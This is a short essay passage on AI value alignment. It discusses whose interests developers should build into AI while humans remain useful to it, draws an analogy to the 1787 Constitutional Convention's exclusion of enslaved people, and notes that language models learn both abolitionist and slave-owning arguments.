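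Developers also have to decide whose interests count, and they should include those people in the target before anyone can do without them. Hutchins and Waldner have a good answer to the objection that cooperation protects only useful partners. They point out that people are still useful to AI and can use this period to limit concentrated power and build lasting institutions. In 1787, when no single state could dominate the others, the delegates who wrote the American Constitution gave the smaller states some lasting protection, but they did not protect enslaved people, who had no part in the negotiations.

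Heylighen's best answer is that language models learn from texts that include the arguments of abolitionists as well as the laws of slave-owning societies, so a model can learn how people have criticised their own customs. It can learn much more from these texts than from a list of evolved instincts. But it also learns the slave-owners' arguments, and the people who train it have to decide which side's arguments it should act on.
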